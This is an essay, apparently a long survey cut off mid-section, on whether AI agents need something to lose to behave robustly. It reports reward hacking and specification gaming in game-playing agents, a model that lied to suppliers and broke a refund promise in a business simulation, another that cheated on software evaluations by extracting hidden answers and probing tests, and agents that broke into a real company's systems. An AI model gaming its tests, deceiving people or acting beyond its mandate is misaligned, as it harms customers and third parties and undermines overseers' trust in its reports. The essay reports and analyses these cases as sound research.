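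Although these writers disagree about what it takes to have a stake, their case can take the following form:

1. An organism must act or perish.
2. Events are therefore good or bad for it.
3. This makes it sensitive to what is relevant in new situations.
4. Present artificial agents have no such stake.
5. They therefore lack that sensitivity.

The claim that organisms must act or perish is broadly true, with some exceptions. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, almost stop metabolising when dried and revive when water returns, sometimes years later. While dried, they come close to Jonas's description of a machine at rest. A defender of the claim can answer that tardigrades have to act to enter this state and to recover from it.

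Starvation is bad for a mouse and drought is bad for a tree, but neither fact establishes that the organism has a point of view from which it is bad. Froese and Ziemke admit that a precarious metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful perspective. They ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

The argument depends mainly on the step from need to relevance. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain that relevance is difficult for machines because almost anything an agent knows might turn out to matter, and it cannot check everything whenever its circumstances change. They argue that living things avoid this search because their needs already shape what they perceive. A thirsty antelope, for example, can see that the river matters without reviewing the whole landscape.

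In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story that suggests having something to lose is not enough to make behaviour adaptive. A robot whose only task is to look after itself learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that considers all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing irrelevant ones. Both robots have plenty to lose, but an enactivist would say that survival was merely one more goal in their programs and had no effect on how they perceived the room. That may be right, but it means that giving an existing machine something to lose would not solve the problem.

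The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a related objection, which Froese and Ziemke discuss. The same failure can require different remedies in different situations, so an agent often can't work out what to do just from knowing that something is wrong. An animal can tell from its falling energy that it needs food, but not where to look. Froese and Ziemke answer that Ashby's work gives an early proof that simple mechanisms can produce apparently intelligent adaptation. They describe this as only a first step, and Ashby's homeostat adapted by trying settings at random.

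The argument is also ambiguous about what makes an agent sensitive to relevance. This may mean only that the agent responds appropriately when its circumstances change, but enactivists usually also mean that things matter from the agent's own point of view. Robustness requires appropriate responses, whether or not anything matters to the agent. Froese and Ziemke themselves accept that designers have partly reproduced the function of significance in machines, and that the lack of a point of view might not matter to engineers. The argument can therefore be right about meaning without showing that machines with nothing at stake must be brittle.

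### What natural selection explains

Lehman and colleagues' rival explanation, that evolution filters out the lineages that fail, also bears on the step from need to relevance. Ashby had already distinguished two processes that people call adaptation. Over many generations, natural selection produced animals that can shiver. An individual animal then shivers when it gets cold, even if it has never come close to freezing.

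The pond organism *Stentor* shows how much adaptive behaviour natural selection can supply in advance. *Stentor* is a single trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to a surface and draws in food with beating hairs. The biologist Herbert Jennings, whom Ashby quotes at length, directed a stream of carmine grains at it. It first bent to one side. When the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its hairs to throw them off, then contracted into its tube. If the grains were still there each time it came out, it eventually broke loose and swam away. Ashby saw a strong resemblance to the homeostat, since the cell kept changing its behaviour until the irritation stopped. But the homeostat tried its settings in no useful order, whereas *Stentor* usually began with the response that took the least effort and left the most disruptive until last. Natural selection is the obvious explanation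 for this order.

Selection also explains behaviour that an animal's concern for its own survival cannot. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually loses its sting and dies of the wound. Both behaviours make sense if the basic standard for an organism is reproduction rather than its own continued existence. For a sterile worker bee, that means the reproduction of its relatives.

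The philosopher Evan Thompson, a co-author of *The Embodied Mind*, answers that natural selection can only act on individuals that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it presupposes the organisation that enactivists want to explain. Froese and Ziemke adopt this answer. It is a good reason not to treat selection as a complete theory of life, but it does not show that an individual's stake in survival, rather than generations of selection, makes its behaviour so well suited to its surroundings.

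Individual experience also matters. A kitten that singes its paw will behave differently tomorrow, but it can learn from the burn only because it survived. Death can improve behaviour through the survival of other animals, or through inherited warnings such as pain, but the animal that dies learns nothing from it. A learner can therefore benefit only from harm that it notices and survives.

### Rigid animals and hungry gamblers

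Vulnerable animals can persist in useless or dangerous routines, which suggests that having something to lose does not reliably make behaviour flexible. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen studied how greylag geese retrieve eggs that have rolled out of the nest. The goose reaches over the egg with its bill and draws it back. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, the goose often continues the movement to the nest with nothing under its bill. Biologists call such a sequence a fixed action pattern.

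Animals can learn to abandon some routines quickly. Ashby describes ducklings that washed every morning in a flat tin of water. On the sixth morning the tin was dry, and they still went through the motions of washing for about ten minutes. The next day they gave up much sooner, and the day after that they walked up to the tin and left. The ducklings adapted by learning, although the dry tin did not threaten their lives.

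A more serious kind of mistake is the ecological trap, in which the environment changes so that a once reliable cue leads animals to prefer a harmful place. Mayflies find water partly by the polarised light that its surface reflects. Dry asphalt reflects similar light, and *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998), by György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics, showed that mayflies gather and lay their eggs there. The eggs die, so the stakes for the mayfly's offspring are high, but this does not help the mayfly to recognise that the road is the wrong place. Animals can thus be brittle in much the same way as a learned policy that relies on a cue from its training.

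Defenders of the argument can accept that animals sometimes fail. They can say that having something to lose only makes flexible behaviour more likely, or that evolution makes some responses automatic because speed matters more than flexibility. These replies are reasonable, but they make an agent's brittleness weaker evidence that it has nothing to lose.

Even when need affects behaviour, it may not make an animal careful. Suppose a small bird needs ten seeds to survive a cold night. One patch always provides eight seeds, while another provides four or twelve with equal probability. Both average eight, but the reliable patch means certain death and the variable one offers an even chance of survival. If the bird needed only six seeds, the reliable patch would guarantee survival.

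Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. Let R be the amount of food an animal needs, μ the average amount an option provides and σ the spread around that average. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the risk of falling short increases with

z = (R − μ) / σ

When the average exceeds the need, z is negative, and a smaller spread lowers it further, which makes the animal safer. When the average falls below the need, z is positive, and a larger spread lowers it. A well-fed animal should therefore avoid variability, while a starving one should seek it.

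In *An empirical demonstration of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (1980), Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam offered yellow-eyed juncos, small songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds tended to prefer the fixed number when they were taking in more energy than they needed, and the variable number when they were taking in less.

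Later evidence was less favourable. In *Risky theories* (1996), Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed the experiments and found that animals tended to avoid variable amounts of food but to prefer variable delays before it arrived. The energy-budget rule does not readily explain this difference, and the switch it predicts appeared in only some experiments. Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden also judged the support for the rule to be weak in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013).

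One of the more striking positive results comes from *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), in which Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided each plant's roots between a pot with steady nutrients and one with varying nutrients. When the average nutrient level was low, the plants grew more root in the varying pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the steady one.

Hungry animals, then, do not generally gamble, but the reasoning behind the rule still applies to any agent that maximises its chance of staying above a limit. Such an agent will take risks whenever playing safe leads to certain failure, and the gamble may be adaptive by Ashby's definition. A designer therefore cannot make a machine cautious simply by giving it something to lose.

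### Whether a stake has to be biological

Whether present artificial agents lack a stake depends on what counts as one. The simulated walker has none, because a reset undoes every fall. A planetary rover is a less obvious case. Its power and temperature must stay within limits. Its software shuts down equipment when they drift, and if they drift too far the rover may never recover. Nasa lost contact with its rover *Opportunity* in 2018 after a dust storm blocked the sunlight it needed. Jonas would say that a dead rover remains the same object, whereas a dead animal is no longer an animal. That difference is real, but it is unclear how it would affect a rover's ability to cope with a storm.

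Whichever definition we choose, the final step has the same gap as the case for vulnerable bodies, because need may not be the only thing that makes an agent sensitive to what is relevant. Language models offer some evidence of this, since they can often explain why a character in an unfamiliar story feels ashamed, although they have no self-respect to lose. Haugeland's complaint looks much weaker now as a claim about performance. A defender can reply that this ability is also second-hand, because people with something to lose wrote the training text. But that would mean an agent can benefit from stakes that are not its own.

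Another enactivist reply comes from *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), in which Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm works on a problem someone has already defined, whereas an organism must first turn a vague, open-ended situation into a problem it can solve. They think this ability comes from the organism's need to maintain itself and that no algorithm can fully capture it. The supposed advantage would then lie in truly novel situations, where robustness is hardest to test. But learned systems also acquire distinctions that no programmer wrote down, so the argument depends on showing a limit that more learning cannot overcome.

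Kiverstein and colleagues are more hopeful about machines. They acknowledge that engineers have struggled to build an agent that physically produces itself, and they explore an alternative that Di Paolo suggested, based on habits. A habit can also sustain itself. People who drink coffee every morning arrange the kitchen around it and miss it when they go without, so they tend to keep drinking it. A robot might develop a network of sensing and acting patterns that support one another in this way. Events would then be good or bad for the robot depending on whether they maintained or disrupted these patterns, even if it had no metabolism.

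This greatly reduces the role of bodily vulnerability, since a pattern of behaviour can break down without any injury to the body. It also raises a problem about robustness. Smoking, which Kiverstein and colleagues give as another example of a habit, sustains itself while harming the smoker. A robot could likewise protect its habits when the world had changed and it would do better to abandon them.

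To make the idea precise, they turn to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to the principle, we can model organisms as acting to stay in the states that are typical of their kind. A fish on dry land, for example, receives sensations that are very improbable for a fish. If p(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's model, its surprise is −ln p(o). Free energy, F, is a quantity that the agent can calculate more easily and that is never smaller than the surprise:

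F ≥ −ln p(o)

By keeping its free energy, F, low, the agent indirectly limits its surprise. But the same mathematics can describe two pendulums synchronising, and pendulums have no goals. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that we can merely describe this way from those that choose actions to reduce the free energy they expect in the future. Their example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learned to move towards food.

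Critics object that the mathematics applies only when an agent and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas a living agent actively controls the exchange. They also say the mathematics leaves out the lasting effects of an organism's history. Kiverstein and colleagues think models with more changeable dynamics could answer the objection about history, but say they know of nobody who has built one.

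Sims also denies that intelligent machines must be biological. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency, when disturbed, to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. He considers three features necessary, but not sufficient, for self-concern in living things. First, an organism controls how it obtains and uses energy. Second, the parts of its body that interact with the world carry information about its own condition as well as its surroundings. Third, its cells, its organs and the organism as a whole depend on one another to survive.

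A robot that seeks out its charger already has some control over its energy, and pressure sensors in a soft skin could register both an object and the strain on the skin. Common fate is harder to reproduce, because a robot's wheels are undamaged when its battery dies. Sims suggests that processes that function like those of living things might be enough. If so, engineers would have to work out which of these functions make an agent more robust, and whether any work only when the agent can suffer lasting harm.

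## How agents exploit games and simulations where failure costs nothing

Researchers can use video games to directly examine the claim that artificial agents go wrong because nothing can harm them. Agents have been trained on old games since the early 2010s, partly because games are cheap to run and record scores automatically. The agents have often scored well in ways nobody intended, and some have learned to die on purpose. People who argue that agents need vulnerable bodies would expect this behavior from a player that loses nothing by dying.

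If agents exploit games and simulations because failure does them no lasting harm, an agent that can suffer such harm should find fewer exploits worthwhile. But if exploits have other causes, a vulnerable agent might exploit its surroundings just as readily and get hurt doing so.

### Three causes of exploits

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 cases in which an agent met the literal terms of its task without achieving what the designer wanted. It attributes some to badly chosen rewards and others to bugs in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides such cases in much the same way, based partly on whether researchers fixed the problem by changing the reward or repairing the game, though the paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

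Neither work lists free failure as a separate cause, but the argument about vulnerability depends on it. That makes at least three possible causes:

- Failure is free. It takes nothing from the agent that the agent needs later, because the score ignores the loss or because a reset or a spare life undoes it.
- The reward measures the wrong thing. The best way to collect it is not the intended task, even when the game works exactly as its makers designed it.
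- The simulator has a bug. It allows something that its makers never meant to allow.

One exploit can have several causes. They can be checked by imagining each one removed in turn and asking whether the behaviour would still benefit the agent. The simulated walker's reckless sprint has two causes. The sprint would lose its advantage if falling carried a large enough penalty, or if a fall ended the walking for good and the agent counted all the distance it would lose.

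### Dying on purpose

The best-known case comes from *Road Runner*, an Atari game based on the cartoon. *OCAtari* (2023), a software library for research on Atari games, summarizes the game's rules. The player starts with three lives and runs along a desert road, chased by a coyote. The player earns points by eating birdseed and destroying the coyote, and loses a life if caught by the coyote or if they run into a truck, land mine, cliff edge or falling rock.

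By 2016 researchers knew that learned agents sometimes died deliberately in this game. An agent that died at the right moment on the first level had to repeat part of it, and could score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) claims that a human player would never get stuck in this pattern.

An agent can sometimes raise its score by deliberately losing a life and replaying ground it has already covered. Failure without a penalty is clearly one cause, since the agent needs a spare life to do this. The scoring system is another, because it awards points for the same ground again.

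In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found an even stranger case in *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. They trained agents using a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, a program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had each play a game, and combined the 50 best into the network for the next round. Each game lasted several lives, because the researchers wanted to allow strategies that extended beyond a single death.

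One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the jump.

This result complicates the view of Lehman and colleagues that organisms are robust because evolution filtered them. The program that produced the *Q\*bert* agent also rejected hundreds of networks in every round. But it selected by score, so it favoured a network that repeatedly killed its own character, a habit that would wipe out a lineage in nature.

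*First return, then explore* (2020) describes another agent, which played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an explorer searches the rooms of an underground temple. The agent sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, because the game did not penalise it for losing them. It often reached the treasure room with no spare lives, and a bug in the research version of the game then kept it from moving on to the next level. To avoid the bug, the researchers ended each of this agent's episodes at its first death, which also removed any benefit from dying.

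### Scores that reward the wrong thing

An early example is a program that the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* describes how the program played *Tetris*, in which falling blocks pile up unless the player arranges them in complete rows. It dropped the blocks almost anywhere, as fast as it could, because each one added a little to the score. It paused the game just before a final block would have ended it.

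The program paused the game to avoid losing, which would have been final, so a lack of consequences for failure cannot explain the pause. Its objective included no penalty for refusing to play. A larger penalty for losing would have strengthened the incentive to pause.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

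The fires and crashes show that damage had little consequence for the agent, but the reward was the more important cause of its circling. If the game had rewarded progress along the course, the agent would have had no reason to circle, even in an indestructible boat. If the boat could have sunk for good, the agent would have had a reason to circle more carefully, but the lagoon might still have earned it more reward than the race. Dharna and colleagues point out that the layout of the course mattered too, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle without a lagoon. OpenAI suggested that agents might avoid such mistakes by imitating people, receiving human feedback or learning from many similar games, none of which requires a boat that can sink.

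*NetHack*, a dungeon game first released in 1987, provides a rough test of whether permanent death would help, because the player has one character and its death normally ends the game. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back out. Agents succeed so rarely that a reward for success alone would teach them almost nothing, so researchers usually reward them with the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of going deeper.

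Death in training was permanent for the character, but the agent then started a new game. The lack of spare lives did not make the agents pursue the amulet. It may have encouraged camping, since a character that stayed on the easier levels could keep scoring for longer.

### Bugs and learned worlds

A different *Q\*bert* agent found a bug in the game. After finishing the first level, it jumped between platforms in what looked like a random order. The platforms then began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million without the game moving on to the next level. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary programs, puts the previous record at about 24,000. Developers of the original *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug. The exploit was brittle. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same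 network 30 times with slightly different openings, it scored poorly in 22 of the runs.

Such bugs can reward an agent whether or not it has anything to lose. In a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, two teams of simulated agents could move boxes, ramps and walls. The early playground had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the boundary.

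Agents sometimes use an exploit even when it hurts them later in the same game. OpenAI researchers trained a *Minecraft* agent to imitate videos of human players, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed the menu quickly enough, an item it had not made appeared in its inventory. The reward program counted the item, but the agent could not use it, and without a working crafting table it could not make the wooden pickaxe it needed to progress. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent whose imitation training had concentrated on the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers suspected that it had learned the basic steps better. If so, better experience solved the problem without raising the stakes.

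Some simulators are neural networks that have learned to predict what a game will do next. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one on a version of the shooting game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is how long the player survives. One part of the model compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another predicted how those numbers would change. A small controller then practised entirely inside the predictions.

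Inside the model of the game, some controllers learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. When the model's predictions contained little randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than a player who moved at random. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, and the controller then averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

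The controller was trained only to survive, yet it learned to rely on fireballs disappearing for reasons that didn't apply in the real game. If its designers had given it a fragile body, the first real fireball could have destroyed it before it discovered the mistake.

Such exploits also occur in physical hardware. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal, and they tested every candidate on physical equipment. One successful circuit acted as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers instead of generating a steady signal itself. Bird and Layzell had overlooked the radio waves in the room. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption about the world, which can persist even without a simulator.

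### What a penalty for dying achieved

The obvious way to stop an agent from dying deliberately is to penalize death. Saunders and colleagues tried this as a comparison in a study of how people can supervise agents during training. The outcomes they treated as catastrophes were dying on the first level of *Road Runner* and moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, a simple game of electronic table tennis. Moving the paddle there does no harm in ordinary *Pong*, so the prohibition is arbitrary.

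For the first few hours, a person blocked every forbidden action. After that, nothing blocked the agent, but it received a penalty for each catastrophe. The penalty was larger than the best total score that agents had achieved without supervision, by 15,000 in *Road Runner* and 46 in *Pong*, so even that score could not make up for a single catastrophe.

Agents without supervision or penalties caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer, but they did not stop causing them. In *Road Runner*, the agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly and drastically lowered its score.

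To find out why the problem persisted, the researchers studied a *Pong* agent that had mastered the game while a separate program blocked its forbidden moves. They counted how often it attempted one. There were two likely explanations. The agent chose its moves partly at random, so it might occasionally pick a bad one, or it might have forgotten that such moves were bad. To test these explanations, the researchers turned off the randomness, the learning, or both.

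| How the agent chose moves | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly by chance | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the move it favoured most | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing chance increased the agent's attempts at forbidden moves while it was still learning, which suggests that accidents were not the main problem. When the researchers stopped the learning, the attempts became rare or ceased. The agent's probability of making a forbidden move kept drifting long after it had mastered the game, from about one in a billion to as high as 0.3.

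Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same connections for different situations. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer experiences the penalty there, and learning about the rest of the game gradually alters the connections that stored the lesson. Eventually the agent returns to the bottom and has to learn about the penalty again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already described this pattern of forgetting and relearning. In one of its test tasks, an agent on a slope can avoid dying by turning back above a certain height, yet it still dies from time to time.

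The researchers demonstrated forgetting only in *Pong*, so the *Road Runner* deaths may have had another cause. But the result exposes a weakness in the case for making agents vulnerable. A learner that forgets in this way would have to injure itself repeatedly to remember that injury is harmful. Animals seem to retain such lessons better, since rats often avoid a food for weeks after it has made them sick once. Stopping the *Pong* agent's learning protected its memory, but an agent that no longer learns is less able to adapt when its world changes.

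### Three lives or one

A penalty can fail even if the agent remembers it perfectly. Consider a simplified version of *Road Runner* with three lives. Reaching the end of level 1 earns the agent 50 points, and if it dies there, it can replay the level for another 50. An agent that goes on to level 2 always dies there, earning 20 points per life. The agent can also stand still at the end of level 1, where nothing attacks it.

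An agent that plays as intended earns 50 points for finishing level 1 and then 20 in level 2 with each of its three lives, for a total of 110. It can earn more by deliberately dying after it finishes level 1, so that it replays the level. If it does this until it has one life left, then finishes level 1 a third time and goes on to level 2, it earns 50 three times and 20 once, for a total of 170.

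Suppose the designer now deducts a penalty, c, for every death. Both strategies use up all three lives and lose 3c, so the exploit stays 60 points ahead however large the penalty is. But the penalty makes standing still more attractive. An agent that replays level 1 twice and then stops there earns 150 points and dies only twice, while one that stops after its first pass earns 50 and never dies.

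| Penalty per death | Honest play | Replay level 1, then enter level 2 | Replay level 1, then stand still | Stand still after the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | **170** | 150 | 50 |
| 10 | 80 | **140** | 130 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 80 | **90** | 50 |
| 60 | −70 | −10 | 30 | **50** |

Once the penalty for dying is above 20, the agent loses more than it gains from the last trip into level 2, so it does better to stand still on its last life. Above 50, replaying level 1 is no longer worthwhile either, and the agent does best to stand still after the first pass. Honest play is never the best choice, whatever the penalty. A very large penalty leads to something like the paused *Tetris* game, where the agent stops playing to avoid losing.

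If we remove two of the lives and the penalty, honest play earns 50 and then 20, for a total of 70. An agent that dies on purpose after level 1 earns only 50, because it has no life left to replay the level. Permanent death therefore makes honest play score higher, which no uniform penalty could do.

This supports the claim that unpenalized failure matters, but making death permanent is not the only fix. The designer could keep all three lives and reward level 1 only once. Honest play would still earn 110, while the exploit would fall to 70. Penalizing only deaths on level 1 would also work, because honest play involves none, and any penalty above 30 would make honest play the best choice. Saunders and colleagues used a very large penalty of this kind. Their agent therefore had no incentive to keep dying, so the fact that it did points to a fault in how it learned.

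Atari researchers often treat each lost life as a terminal state during training, so the agent behaves as if no further reward were possible after a death, even when the game continues. In the example, such an agent would compare 70 for going on with 50 for dying, and go on. It would earn 110, because the game would still give it two more lives.

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without treating a lost life as the end of the game. With this technique, the agent's score rose much faster in *Breakout*, and the agent did better throughout in the submarine game *Seaquest*. Losing a life can be the best policy in *Road Runner* and *Q\*bert*, although the paper's justification for the technique was that people know at once that losing a life is bad and that such cases are hard to imagine. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, leaves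 the technique off by default, partly because it makes agents worse at some games by preventing them from learning what actually follows a lost life.

Walking simulators use a similar reset when they end an episode after a fall. Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a simulated humanoid while searching for as many different ways of walking as possible. One policy fell over immediately and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. The reset had prevented this exploit, even though a fall could not damage the simulated body and the agent could always start again.

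### Players who can starve

People, like other animals, are vulnerable to harm, but this doesn't stop them from using exploits. Speedrunners, for example, compete to finish video games as quickly as possible. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a player who dies inside a dungeon can continue from its entrance. After collecting what they need from a distant room, speedrunners may let the hero die because it is quicker than walking back, a trick they call a death warp.

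Saunders and colleagues claim that a human would never get stuck in the *Road Runner* exploit. That may still be true for ordinary play, because a person usually understands what the game's designer intended and would get bored repeating the same stretch of road. But people who care only about finishing quickly will sacrifice lives much as the agents did, so the rules of the contest matter more here than the player's body.

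The hero's death in a game does not hurt the player, as a defender of vulnerability can object, but this narrows the benefit that a vulnerable body could bring. Such a body gives its owner a reason to avoid failures that damage it, but not failures that harm only a character on a screen, a customer's bank account or a distant machine. For example, a robot with delicate hands might handle a hot pan carefully and still file false reports about the kitchen.

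Rats are a harder case, because their own lives were at stake. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a weak electric current in certain parts of the brain. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar pressing for food under conditions of deprivation* (1965), Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague named Lindy made hungry rats choose between this current and food, which the rats could earn only during a short daily session. When a second lever stimulated the hypothalamus, some rats pressed it so persistently that they neglected the food lever to the point of starvation. Rats with electrodes in the septum continued to feed themselves.

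Like the lagoon in *CoastRunners*, the stimulation lever supplied a signal that normally accompanies something useful, but without the useful thing. Some of the rats still exploited it, even though they had living bodies and an urgent need, and could not start over if they died.

To get this result, the experimenters had to bypass the senses with an electrode in the brain, and the short feeding session forced the animals to choose between food and stimulation. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (1964), Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer found that rats with constant access to both kept themselves fed, so animals are not always helpless against such temptations. Vulnerability may have helped to shape the appetites that protected these rats, but it did not guarantee protection when the reward signal did not match what the body needed.

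### Caves, shops and software tests

Agents built on language models still try to exploit failure that has little consequence, even though the models contain a great deal of information about how people play games. In 2025 Anthropic broadcast its model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*, in which the player explores a world with a team of fighting creatures. If all the creatures faint, the player loses some money and wakes up at a Pokémon Center, where the creatures recover. Claude got stuck in a cave and decided to let its whole team faint, expecting to arrive in the town on the other side. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Claude had misunderstood the rule. The game returns players to the last Pokémon Center they used, so the plan took Claude backwards.

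An earlier agent got stuck in *Pokémon Red* for a different reason. Its designer, Peter Whidden, rewarded it for seeing new screens to encourage it to explore. Dharna and colleagues report that it stopped in the first town to watch the animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. Making the creatures' injuries permanent would not have helped, because watching flowers was safe.

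Simulated businesses add the risk of bankruptcy, which is closer to a threat of death. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with 500 dollars, paid a daily fee of two dollars and went out of business if it could not pay for ten days in a row. Despite this risk, even the better models were unreliable. In some runs, they misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

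In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a later version, and the model made much more money, partly through dishonesty. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year, and the score counted only the money, so this was mainly a problem with the reward. A stronger threat of bankruptcy would have given the model more reason to withhold the refund.

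Exploits also affect how well researchers can measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass.

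METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
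| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Penalising such behaviour in training could teach a model to hide its exploits, because a penalty falls only on those that someone notices. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was easy to see, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. The consequences can also extend beyond the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of a real company, and no reset could undo the intrusion.

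## Irreversible loss, and what training with resets leaves out

The intrusion of July 2026 was an irreversible loss, one that no later action can undo. Resets keep such losses out of most training, but Lehman and colleagues think resets are only part of the problem. They call reinforcement learning "time-blind" and attribute this to several assumptions that simplify the mathematics but make the future look more predictable than it is.

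### A world that starts again

The usual theory does not distinguish the world in which an agent trains from the world in which it will work. In effect, the agent is tested on tasks it has already practised. Engineers often vary the training conditions to counter this, and some go further with meta-learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to pick up a new one. Lehman and colleagues doubt that this teaches an agent to handle surprises. After enough practice, the agent only has to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already has, which does not prepare it for an unfamiliar kind.

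Training treats each episode as separate, so it doesn't record slow damage, such as motor wear, that builds up across episodes. Many algorithms also learn from batches that mix old and recent experience without recording when each event happened. A rare catastrophe can have little effect on learning when it is mixed with thousands of ordinary events, whereas a child who touches a hot stove usually learns from that one burn. Researchers have built agents that store individual episodes and consult them later, but the designer usually has to decide what to store and when to retrieve it.

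Some algorithms drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The theory behind these methods often assumes that the world is ergodic, which here means that the agent can always get back to where it was. Under that assumption no mistake is permanent, so the theory leaves out irreversible losses, which matter most.

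### A disaster a thousand steps away

Discounting gives distant harm little weight in an agent's decisions. At a discount factor of 0.99, an event 1,000 steps ahead keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.004 per cent. If a disaster at that distance meant a loss of a million points, avoiding it would be worth about 43 points to the agent now.

| Discount factor | Weight after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
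|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The discount factor limits how many decisions ahead an agent looks, and the time those decisions span varies between machines. A thousand steps take eight seconds for the simulated walker but almost three years for a program that makes one decision a day. A setting that is sensible for one machine can therefore be reckless for another.

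A distant disaster also counts for more in the agent's decisions as it gets closer, so discounting does little harm if the agent can still avoid the disaster at the last moment. It does a lot of harm if prevention has to start early, as with a bearing that needs oil months before it would seize, because the loss may become unavoidable before it counts enough to change the agent's choice.

Designers can push the discount factor closer to 1, but Lehman and colleagues point out that learning then tends to slow down, because each action gets credit or blame for a longer run of later events, most of which it did not cause. They contrast this with evolution, which has no time horizon. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and still died out, partly because early jawed fish hunted them. The comparison makes evolution look a little better than it is, since selection penalises a lineage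 for a disaster only after the disaster has happened.

### One robot or a thousand

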